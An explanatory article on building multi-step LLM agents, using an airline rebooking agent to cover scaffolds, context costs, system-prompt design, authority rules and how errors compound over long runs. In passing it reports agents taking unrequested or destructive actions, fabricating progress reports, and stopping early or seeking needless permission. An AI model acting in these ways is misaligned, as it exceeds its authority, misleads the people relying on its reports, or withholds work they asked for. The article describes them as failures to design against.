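# Designing prompts and scaffolds for reliable multi-step LLM agents

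## What an LLM agent is made of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop by ordinary software, which prompts the model for an action, carries out the action, returns the result as text, and repeats. Companies use agents to write and test code, search the web, and handle customer requests that require changing a database. The software around the model is called the scaffold. It includes the loop, the tools the model can call, the rules for what text the model receives, and the checks and limits on its actions.

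A model alone is not an agent. It runs no lasting loop, and according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026), the surrounding software must supply at least memory to carry state from one call to the next and tools to act on anything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, however good its model is. This excludes a single question to a chatbot, as well as workflows, in which code rather than the model fixes the order of the steps.

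### A model call keeps no memory

Model calls are stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Much of a scaffold's work follows from this. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because its software resends the transcript with every message. Similarly, an agent's scaffold must package anything new together with all past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at each turn (Anthropic, *Agent Harness Design*, 2026).

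Model providers now offer to store the conversation history. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a conversation on its servers, so the scaffold sends only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a comparable service. These features save the scaffold some bookkeeping but don't give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in the conversation as input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

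### One run, step by step

Take a support agent at an airline. It is a simplified cousin of one that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built to test agents on simulated customers, with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. A customer asks the agent to move both passengers on booking K7QX2M from the 9:10 flight to the 18:40 flight on the same day, and to charge the card on file for whatever the change costs. (The τ-bench agent would first have to list the details and get an explicit yes. Approval in the opening message keeps the example short.)

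| Step | What the model produces | What the scaffold returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to look up booking K7QX2M | Two passengers, economy class, 9:10 flight, one card on file |
| 2 | A request for the fare rules | Economy: $45 per passenger for a change. Basic economy: no changes |
| 3 | A request to calculate 2 × 45 | 90 |
| 4 | A request to charge $90 to the card | Payment accepted |
| 5 | A request to move the booking to the 18:40 flight | Booking updated |
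| 6 | A message confirming the new flight and the charge | Nothing: the run ends |

Each row is a step, one pass through the loop. The requests in the first five rows are tool calls, pieces of structured text that name a tool and fill in its arguments, such as a booking code or an amount. The scaffold parses the text, runs the matching code and passes the result back to the model, so the model never accesses the airline's database directly. The six steps make up one run, an attempt at the task from start to finish, and the full record of a run is its trajectory.

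The loop stops at the last row because that row contains no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which repeats the cycle until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. That message may be an answer or a question. Some runs would never reach that point, so a scaffold also needs a hard limit. Yao and colleagues limited every τ-bench task to 30 actions.

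The context is all the text that the model receives at a given step. At step 1 the airline agent's context has three parts. The system prompt comes first, the standing instructions that the scaffold places before every request. In τ-bench this is the airline's entire policy: the current date and time, the baggage allowance for each membership tier, the conditions for a refund, an instruction to make only one tool call at a time, and the cases in which to hand the customer to a human. Then come the tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, its purpose and the format of its arguments. The customer's message is last. (The order varies by provider, and scaffolds often add facts about the setting; Codex, for instance, inserts the current folder and a description of which files the agent may change.)

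By step 4 all of this is still there, word for word, and the scaffold has appended six more items: the calls for the booking record, the fare rules and the calculation, each followed by its result. The model has to produce a charge of $90 from that text. It has no direct view of the database, so it must determine whether the passengers hold economy tickets from the booking record returned at step 1 and anything it wrote along the way, right or wrong.

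Resending everything has a price, which a small calculation makes plain. Suppose the system prompt, tool descriptions and customer's message take $F$ = 2,000 tokens, and each step adds $a$ = 300. The model then receives 2,000 tokens at step 1, 2,900 at step 4 and 3,500 at step 6. Over a run of $n$ steps the total input is

$$nF + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which comes to 16,500 tokens for the six steps. For a run of 100 steps it is 1,685,000 tokens, although the context at the last step holds only 31,700. The growth is quadratic, as Bolin readily admits of Codex. In practice caching removes most of the cost. If a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for the reused part. This gives scaffolds a strong reason to append and not to edit: when the working folder changes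 in the middle of a conversation, Codex adds a message about the change and leaves the old one standing. Even so, input is where the money tends to go. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that it made up 95.9% of the cost of a GPT-4o agent on their retail tasks, which they put down to the long policy and tool descriptions.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. Six steps use only a small part of it, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The scaffold then needs something like compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary.

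Another way to keep a context small is to use a subagent, a second instance of the model that gets part of the task and a fresh context. Suppose the airline's fare rules run to two hundred pages. At step 2, the main agent could send the question "what does it cost to change an economy ticket?" to a subagent that has its own system prompt and a single tool for reading the rules. The subagent works through the pages in its own loop and returns one line, $45 per passenger, so the two hundred pages never enter the main agent's context. But the subagent may lack information it needs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent in which each subagent starts with an empty message history. An airline subagent built the same way would have only the booking details that the main agent included in its request, and it could not recover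 the word "economy" if the request left it out.

### Where the loop came from

The design grew out of a prompting technique. In 2022, language models often failed at multi-step arithmetic problems when the prompt asked for the answer immediately. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models would write out intermediate steps if the prompt included a few worked solutions. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the answer right. However, the model receives no outside information while it writes these steps, so if it misremembers a fact early on, the later steps will not correct it.

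*ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) added that contact by alternating reasoning with actions. Its formal description still fits today's agents. At step $t$, the agent chooses its next action $a_t$ based on a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains the observations and actions so far. Ordinary actions, such as a Wikipedia search, return an observation. ReAct also allows any string of language as an action, which the paper calls a thought. A thought has no outside effect and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, where later steps can use it. The airline model might write, between steps 2 and 3, that the tickets are economy and there are two passengers, so the fee is twice 45.

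ReAct's initial results were mixed. With Google's PaLM-540B model, ReAct got 60.9% right on a fact-checking test, against 56.3% for chain-of-thought and 58.9% for actions without thoughts. On a test of questions that need several Wikipedia pages, it scored 27.4%, slightly behind chain-of-thought's 29.4%. In a manual check of failures on the second test, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's, but ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) later traced ReAct's gains in a household text game mostly to worked examples that closely matched the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions.

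The loop lasted, but the hand-written format of thoughts and actions gave way to tool calling that developers train into the model. In the τ-bench experiments of 2024, tool calling already did better than text-based ReAct with the strongest models. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement in agents' abilities to this kind of training, in which models practise planning and using tools on tasks with checkable results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes how engineers' attention shifted from the wording of a single prompt to the choice of what enters the context, and then to the whole runtime around the model, though all three remain in use together.

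### Scaffold and harness

The literature is inconsistent about what to call that runtime. Many sources from 2026 say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Anthropic defines a harness as "the software scaffolding around a model", meaning the loop, tools, context handling and guardrails.

Some authors do distinguish "scaffold" from "harness", but in different ways. For Bui, scaffolding assembles the agent (its system prompt, tool descriptions and list of subagents) before the first prompt, and the harness does everything afterwards, such as running tools and compacting the context. Reid and colleagues divide the two by function. Their harness runs the loop and translates the model's output into actions, and their scaffold is the additional software that supplies tools, memory or planning aids. Software that preserves notes during a long run would therefore be part of the harness for Bui and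 part of the scaffold for Reid and colleagues.

The division by time also fails once an agent is running. OpenDev rebuilds its system prompt and tool descriptions whenever the set of available tools changes, for example after it connects to an outside service, and it rebuilds the agent when the user picks another model. If the airline connects a hotel-booking service between steps 3 and 4, the context at step 4 opens with a different tool list from the one at step 1, and there seems to be little point in asking whether the new list belongs to assembly or to run time. Gertler and colleagues make this objection and use one word for the whole layer, which seems right. "Scaffold" serves as well as "harness", and readers who see "harness" in a recent source can nearly always read it as "scaffold".

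Gertler and colleagues count eight parts in this layer. The airline agent would need seven of them: a way to decide when a run stops, a way to assemble the context, the tools, the written procedures, a permission rule for large refunds, logs of what the agent did, and error handling for when the payment service times out. The eighth, a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, matters more for agents that run code.

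An agent's score reflects both its model and its scaffold, and the scaffold can make a large difference. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 coding tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, so the exact ratio means little, and the test did not equalise computing effort. On another benchmark, GPT-4o also did better in one scaffold than another, solving 21.5% of the hard tasks in a scaffold built for them and 6.7% in a general-purpose one.

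### What the designer has to settle

The airline can seldom change the model, but it can change the system prompt, the tools and the rest of the scaffold. It has to do so before it knows who will write in or what they will ask. It therefore needs to know how to instruct a system that will take six or sixty steps with nobody reading along to correct it. It also needs to know why errors build up across those steps, and how fast. The charge at step 4 depends on the fee from step 3, which depends on the fare class from step 1, and a mistake in any of them stays in the context for the rest of the run. Finally, it needs a way to find out whether it can rely on the agent. The same request can produce a different trajectory tomorrow, so one run that ends with the right flight and the right charge is weak evidence about the next thousand.

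## A prompt for a person and a prompt for an agent

Most people learn to write prompts by chatting with an assistant such as ChatGPT, and the advice for that setting is short. OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026) recommends stating the task, giving some context and describing the output you want. Its example is a prompt about a week in Prague with a two-year-old who loves trains. It also says that no single perfect prompt exists, and compares prompting to a conversation with a colleague in which you rephrase until the other person understands. This is good advice for a traveller, but the airline from the previous section can't rely on rephrasing because nobody at the airline takes part in the conversation.

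### What differs, and why

In a chat, a person reads the output before anything happens. If the Prague itinerary puts a museum on the day it closes, the parent can ask for another day, even if they never wrote down that the museum had to be open. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes such requirements as so obvious that the user would never write them down, but would recognise them on sight. An agent's output goes to the scaffold, which acts on it and puts the result into the context for the next step. When the airline agent requests a charge of $90, the scaffold charges $90. If the fee was wrong, the customer may learn of it from a card statement, and the agent has meanwhile gone on to rebook the flight. The designer therefore has to write down beforehand the requirements that a chat user can wait to recognise in the output.

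The parent also writes for one trip, whereas the airline writes one system prompt for every customer. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives this as the reason a system prompt can't be as specific as a prompt for one task. For example, the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to set a default of no code comments and limit any comment to one short line. That was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for complex code that needed a longer explanation. Anthropic replaced the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code, which the agent can check in each case. Similarly, the airline can replace "charge $45 per passenger", which fails for a customer on a basic economy ticket, with "charge the fee that the fare rules give for this ticket".

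A chat ends when the person has what they wanted, but an agent's loop ends when the model stops calling tools, so the model in effect decides when to stop and can do so too early or too late. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model sometimes ends its turn by announcing the next step instead of taking it, or by asking permission for work the user has already requested. Other agents keep searching long after they have enough to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers developers who want more persistence an instruction to keep going until the problem is solved and never to hand back because of uncertainty. This instruction carries little risk when a coding agent works on files it can restore, but an airline agent that can't tell which of two bookings the customer means should hand back to the customer.

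Finally, a chatbot without tools can recommend cancelling a flight but can't cancel it. An agent has tools, and a list of those tools doesn't specify when it may use them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the model occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5 also reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. So the designer has to state what the agent may do and whose approval it needs.

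### The airline task, written both ways

Here is what the traveller might type into a chatbot:

> We have seats on the 9:10 on Friday, two of us in economy, but I now have a meeting that morning. Could we switch to the 18:40, and what would that usually cost? Write me a short, polite message asking the airline for the change.

The prompt is good, although it leaves out the booking code, the airline's name and the exact ticket type. If the draft has a blank for the code, the traveller fills it in. If the chatbot guesses a fee of $75, the guess does no harm, because the airline will quote the real one.

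The airline's system prompt for the same task could read like this:

```text
Goal. Carry out what customers ask for on their existing bookings.

The task is successful when the booking record shows the change the customer asked for, the charge equals the fee in the fare rules for that ticket, and your last message gives the new flight, the amount charged and anything left undone.

Constraints. Take fees and conditions from the fare rules, never from
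memory. Check that the new flight has seats before you take payment.

You may look up bookings, rules and seats without asking. Before you charge a card or change a booking, state the flight and the total and wait for a yes. If the customer has already agreed to pay whatever the change costs, treat that as a yes up to $100. Leave refunds to staff.

If you're missing a fact, try your tools first. If they don't have it, ask the customer for that fact only. Don't guess a booking, a date or a fare class.

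Stop. Stop when the success conditions hold, when the rules forbid the
request, or when only the customer or staff can supply what you need.
If a payment times out, check whether it went through before you retry.
After two failures, hand over to staff and list what you have done.
```

The customer in the previous section had agreed to pay whatever the change cost, so under this prompt the agent can charge $90 for two passengers without asking again. For three passengers the total is $135, so the agent has to ask before charging it.

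If the prompt leaves out the goal, the agent has tools and a policy but no stated job. When a customer writes "can you move us to the 18:40?", it may reply only that economy tickets allow changes, without making the change. The problem is familiar enough that OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a sample instruction to treat "can you..." and "help me..." as requests for action. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes the same problem in Claude, which sometimes only suggests changes when a user asks it to "suggest some changes" but wants them made.

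The success criteria matter most when something goes wrong halfway. Suppose the payment succeeds but the request to move the booking returns an error. An agent with no criteria could still tell the customer that they are on the 18:40, in the same words as after a successful run. The first criterion gives the agent a record to look up before it writes that message. Anthropic's own tests provide some support for this. It found that an instruction to check each progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated fabricated status reports from Fable 5, even on tasks designed to elicit them, though it gives no figures.

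The constraints stop the agent from relying on the model's general knowledge of airlines, which may come from other carriers and other years. Without the first, the agent might waive the fee because many airlines do. Without the second, it might charge $90 for a flight that turns out to be full, and the customer would need a refund the agent has no authority to give.

Without the authority line, the agent's behavior depends on the model. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it might check with the customer at several points where it could proceed. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6, without guidance, might take actions that are difficult to reverse, so it might charge the card as soon as the customer mentions the 18:40. An airline that leaves this line out and later switches models could go from one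 failure to the other without changing its prompt.

The line on missing information covers cases where a customer gives a surname that matches two bookings. An agent that lacks this line may pick one of the bookings without asking. It may also ask the customer for the fare class, which is in the booking record and which many customers don't know.

Stop rules matter when, for example, the payment service times out and the charge may or may not have gone through. An agent told only to finish will send the charge again, and the customer may pay $180. An agent with no stop rules might also give up at the first timeout and leave the customer with no flight and no explanation. The scaffold's limit on the number of actions will eventually end the loop, but possibly between the payment and the rebooking.

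These lines only make the right behaviour more likely. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warns of an "illusion of control" among people who write that an instruction will "ensure" something. Software must enforce any limit that has to hold every time, like the one on refunds.

### The structure in OpenAI's guide

The airline prompt resembles a template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which has seven parts.

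| Part | What it contains | For the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The model's function and setting, in a sentence or two | Support agent for existing bookings |
| Personality | Tone, and how the agent works with people | Polite and brief |
| Goal | The outcome that the user should see | The requested change is in place |
| Success criteria | What must be true before the final answer | Record updated, charge equals fee |
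| Constraints | Limits from policy, safety, business, evidence and side effects | Fees from the fare rules only |
| Output | Sections, length and tone of the answer | New flight, amount, anything left undone |
| Stop rules | When to retry, fall back, abstain, ask or stop | Hand over after two failed payments |

OpenAI recommends keeping each part of the prompt short and adding detail only where it changes behaviour. Its customer-service example asks the agent to resolve the issue end to end. The agent succeeds if it bases its decision on the policy and the account data, completes any action the policy allows before it replies, and reports what it did and what blocked it. If evidence is missing, it asks for the smallest missing field. The example leaves the order of the steps to the model, which some evidence supports. OpenAI also advises reserving words like "always" and "never" for rules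 without exceptions, and writing a decision rule wherever the agent has to use judgement. "Never take fees from memory" has no exceptions, but "always ask before acting" needs some, because otherwise the airline agent would need permission to open a booking.

This template has no separate heading for authority. Authority comes under constraints, as a limit on side effects, while missing information comes under stop rules. For an agent that can take payments, a separate heading for authority seems worth adding, because the staff who review the prompt will want to find that rule quickly.

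### Inspect, change, or ask first

The template also gives no wording for that rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* does, in a policy with three levels. If the user asks for an answer, explanation, review, diagnosis or plan, the agent inspects the relevant material and reports back without changing anything. If the user asks it to change, build or fix something, it makes the local changes the request covers and runs non-destructive checks, both without asking. It needs confirmation before writing to an outside system, taking a destructive action, making a purchase or materially expanding the task. OpenAI advises stating each rule only once, because repeating phrases like "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe actions that the user expects.

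OpenAI's examples are mostly about coding, so the policy has to be adapted for an airline. "What would it cost to move to the 18:40?" is a request to inspect, so the agent should look up the fee and leave the booking alone. The middle level covers very little here, because almost everything the airline agent changes is a live record or somebody's money, while a coding agent can edit a local copy that nobody else sees. At that level, the airline agent can still prepare a change. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 finish all the work it already has authority for before it asks, so that the user approves something concrete. The airline agent would find the fare class, the fee and the free seats, and then ask one question, "Move both of you to the 18:40 for $90?"

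Anthropic is stricter about money. Its recommended text for agents that handle payments forbids Claude to send any payment itself, even when a person says they have approved it. Claude prepares the request, and a person releases it. For agents whose job includes paying, Anthropic advises leaving out two sentences of that text and having a person approve each payment call instead. The airline agent is one of these. The customer's "yes" in the chat may not be the approval Anthropic has in mind, since the model has to interpret it before making the call. A confirmation button displayed by the scaffold with the exact amount would be safer.

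### From prompt engineering to context engineering

OpenAI's guide *Prompt engineering* defines prompt engineering as writing effective instructions for a model so that it consistently generates content that meets your requirements. The term suited a time when most applications called a model only once, for instance to classify an email or draft a paragraph, and the prompt writer controlled most of what the model received.

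An agent's designer controls much less of the context. In the previous section's cost example, the text present at the start makes up 57% of the context at step 6 and about 6% at step 100. The rest accumulates during the run, and other influences shape it however good the system prompt is.

This is the main argument for the newer term, context engineering. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the strategies for choosing and maintaining the best set of tokens for the model, including everything that comes from outside the prompt. Writing a prompt is a discrete task, while this selection happens again at every step. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* quotes a shorter definition from Bharani Subramaniam of Thoughtworks: "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result". According to the article, the model, a person, or the agent's software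 can decide to load a given piece of context. The airline's scaffold could put the fare rules into every system prompt, or the model could look them up when it needs them, as it did at step 2. In a chat without tools, the person would have to paste them in.

A context with several sources can also contradict itself. Someone who writes a prompt for their own use can contradict themselves too, but they wrote both of the conflicting instructions. When Anthropic staff read transcripts of their own use of Claude Code, they found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic explains that the system prompt, the user's request and the skills (files of instructions that the agent loads when they seem relevant) conflicted. Claude could generally work out what the user meant, but it had to think more to do so. OpenAI has seen conflicting or unclear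 guidance in a skill file make GPT-6 Astra pause early, and recommends stating which source takes priority.

Prompt writing is still useful because the system prompt is part of the context. The airline can write the whole system prompt and the tool descriptions before the first customer arrives.

### Two hard cases

Someone working with a coding agent may send a message every few minutes, read the result and correct it, much as in a chat, but the agent keeps acting between messages. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code contrasts a chatbot, which answers and waits, with Claude Code, which reads files, runs commands and makes changes while the user watches, redirects it or steps away.

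An interactive session with an agent mixes the two kinds of prompt. Each message serves one request, and a person decides when the session is over, so the user can be casual about success criteria and stop rules but needs to be careful about what the agent is allowed to do. By the time the user reads the summary, the agent may have edited a dozen files. Those edits are easy to undo if the project keeps earlier versions, but deleting the only copy of a database can't be undone.

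The right stop rule also depends on whether the user is present. To prevent early stopping, Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5.1 that it is operating autonomously and that the user isn't watching in real time, and reports that this opening has much of the effect of a longer instruction. The statement is false if the user is at the keyboard, and an agent that stops to ask suits that user well. Anthropic also warns that the instruction can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A user who is about to step away has to put more of what a system prompt contains into their next message. Codex has a goal mode for this situation, which OpenAI recommends when the agent needs a clear definition of done that it can keep checking.

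The other case is a chat assistant that searches the web without showing it. A traveller asks what an airline charges to change an economy ticket. The assistant runs three searches, reads two pages and replies in one paragraph. The traveller wrote a personal prompt and got an answer, but in between the assistant ran a loop of actions and observations that somebody had to write instructions for. The GPT-5.5 guide proposes a "retrieval budget" for such loops. The assistant starts with one broad search and searches again only for a listed reason, such as a missing date or a question that the top results don't answer, and not to improve its phrasing.

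Authority hardly matters in this loop because reading a page changes nothing, but it does matter when the agent stops and what it does when evidence is missing. At its low effort setting, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to search and more likely to answer from memory, so Anthropic suggests telling it not to skip a search just because it recognizes a name. A fee from memory looks the same in the reply as one from the airline's current page, so the traveller is less able to correct the answer than it seems. The product contains one prompt of each kind, one written by the developer and the other by the traveller, so it makes more sense to apply the distinction to each prompt than to classify the whole product as a chatbot or an agent.

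### Is the difference only one of degree?

One could object from these cases that there is only one kind of prompt, with more or less detail. OpenAI's advice partly supports this objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that the company's 2026 guide for everyday users covers ChatGPT and Codex in one framework. The guide has four optional parts: goal, context, output and boundaries. One sample boundary asks ChatGPT to prepare a message as a draft and adds "Don't send it", which is effectively an authority statement. Users can also save custom instructions that apply to every later chat, so even a personal prompt may apply to requests its author hasn't thought of yet.

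Much of this is right. The differences in this section are all differences of degree, in how many actions the agent takes before a person looks, how many requests the prompt serves, and how hard an action is to undo. The wording of a good personal prompt and a good system prompt may also overlap a lot.

But differences of degree can still call for different designs. Suppose a prompt leads to a wrong fee in 1 case out of 20. A traveller who uses it once a month will see the error about once every 20 months, and can correct it with another message. An airline that handles 1,000 requests a day will make the error about 50 times a day, and each time the scaffold will charge the card before anyone reads the output. Writing six careful paragraphs to prevent the error would waste the traveller's afternoon, but the airline would be negligent not to write them.

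The instruction "Don't send it" has no effect in a chatbot without access to email, because the chatbot couldn't send the message anyway. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched shortly before the guide, can operate across a user's apps for hours. If those apps include email, the instruction may be the only thing that stops it from sending a draft to a client.

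## Why the chance of success falls as steps are added

Suppose the airline agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its six-step run succeeds only if every step is right, from looking up the booking and reading the fare rules to sending the last message. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the run succeeds 0.99⁶ = 94.1% of the time. At 1,000 requests a day, about 59 runs fail.

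For $N$ steps, each correct with probability $p$, the formula is

$$\Pr(\text{all steps correct}) = p^N.$$

If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. At 99.9% per step, it takes 693 steps.

### From accuracy per step to length of run

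A designer usually starts from the other end, with a success rate $s$ that the run must reach, and wants to know how many steps it can have. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The table rounds $H$ down to whole steps.

| Accuracy per step | Longest run with 50% success | With 90% success | With 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
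| 99.9% | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

When errors are rare, $-\ln p$ is almost equal to the error rate $1-p$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% gains only half a percentage point on a test of single tool calls, which a developer could dismiss as noise, but its 50% horizon rises from 68 steps to 138.

The same formula makes high reliability hard to reach. If the airline wants 99% of its six-step runs to succeed, each step has to be right 99.83% of the time, which allows about one error in 600 steps.

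### The premises behind the formula

The best-known use of this arithmetic is an argument against language models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied the arithmetic to tokens. If each token has a chance $e$ of being an error, a text of $T$ tokens is fully correct with probability $(1-e)^T$. This probability falls to one half after about 70 tokens at $e$ = 1%, and after about 700 at $e$ = 0.1%, so by this argument long outputs should almost never be fully correct.

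Agents now finish software tasks that take far more than 700 tokens, so at least part of the argument doesn't apply to them. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the premises that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. The argument depends on the same premises when it counts steps instead of tokens.

A constant error rate is the least troublesome of these. Suppose five of the airline's steps are right 99.9% of the time and the other, reading the fare rules, is right 90% of the time. The run then succeeds 89.6% of the time. Plugging the average accuracy of 98.25% into $p^N$ gives 89.9%, which is close enough. But the average doesn't show which step causes most of the failures. Making the five good steps perfect would raise success only to 90%, while halving the errors on the fare rules would raise it to 94.5%.

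The independence assumption matters more. If the agent misreads the fare class at step 1, the fee at step 3 and the charge at step 4 will be wrong too, so three wrong steps produce only one failed run. If errors always came in threes, an agent with 99% of its steps right would fail 2% of its six-step runs, rather than the 5.9% expected if errors were independent. So for a given share of wrong steps, clustering usually makes more runs succeed than $p^N$ predicts.

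Evidence suggests that errors cluster. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They caution that harder tasks may account for part of such gaps, since a hard task makes both the first edit and the next more likely to fail. Self-conditioning, the tendency of models to err more once their own errors are in the context, may also contribute to the clustering.

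The formula's biggest flaw is its assumption that agents don't recover from mistakes, but it helps to first see how well curves like $p^N$ fit real agents.

### A half-life for agents

The largest dataset comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks several times each, and fits a curve of agent success against human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

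Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the shape of these curves. It uses the hazard, the chance that a run fails at a given moment provided it hasn't failed before. In steps, with hazard $h_t$ at step $t$, the chance of getting through $N$ steps is

$$S_N = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_N),$$

and if every $h_t$ equals $1-p$, this is $p^N$ again. Ord supposed that the hazard is constant per minute of human working time. Success then decays with task length like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

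The model also determines the horizon at every other success rate from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time and 52-second tasks 99% of the time. According to Ord, a good fit would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The web version of Ord's essay adds that, for a curve of any shape, cutting the hazard at all times by some factor lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor.

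### How well the half-life fits

The predicted ratio of a third can be checked against estimates for specific models. METR's first estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) estimated about 12 hours at 50%, and its analysis implies about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

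| Agent | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard (prediction) | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.10 |

These ratios are uncertain. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting made the curves too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons, so the ratios for the two older models are probably too small. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. Rough corrections for noise in the human times give Opus 4.6 a ratio between 0.17 and 0.20, depending on the curve, which is still well below a third.

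Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that used the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

With $k$ = 1 the hazard is constant, and with $k$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a $k$ below 1, mostly around 0.6, while the human value was about 0.37. With $k$ = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then reach 99% success only on tasks of about 37 seconds, compared with 10 minutes if the hazard were constant.

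Neither number deserves much trust. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. That leaves the airline without a reliable estimate of the 99% horizon, which matters much more to it than the 50% horizon.

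### Do agents get safer as they go?

A falling hazard could mean that an agent becomes more reliable once it has survived the first hour, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of surviving each hour on half of all tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. Over one hour, it succeeds on 72.5% of tasks. A constant hazard would then predict 28% over four hours and 8% over eight, but the mixture gives 44% and 33%. The hazard is constant within every task, and the average falls only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks still running are mostly easy ones.

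METR's data contain a lot of this mixing. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task, across 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The attempts all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had succeeded or failed independently at the success rate for tasks of that length. Much of the apparent randomness in the average therefore comes from consistent differences in which tasks a particular agent can do.

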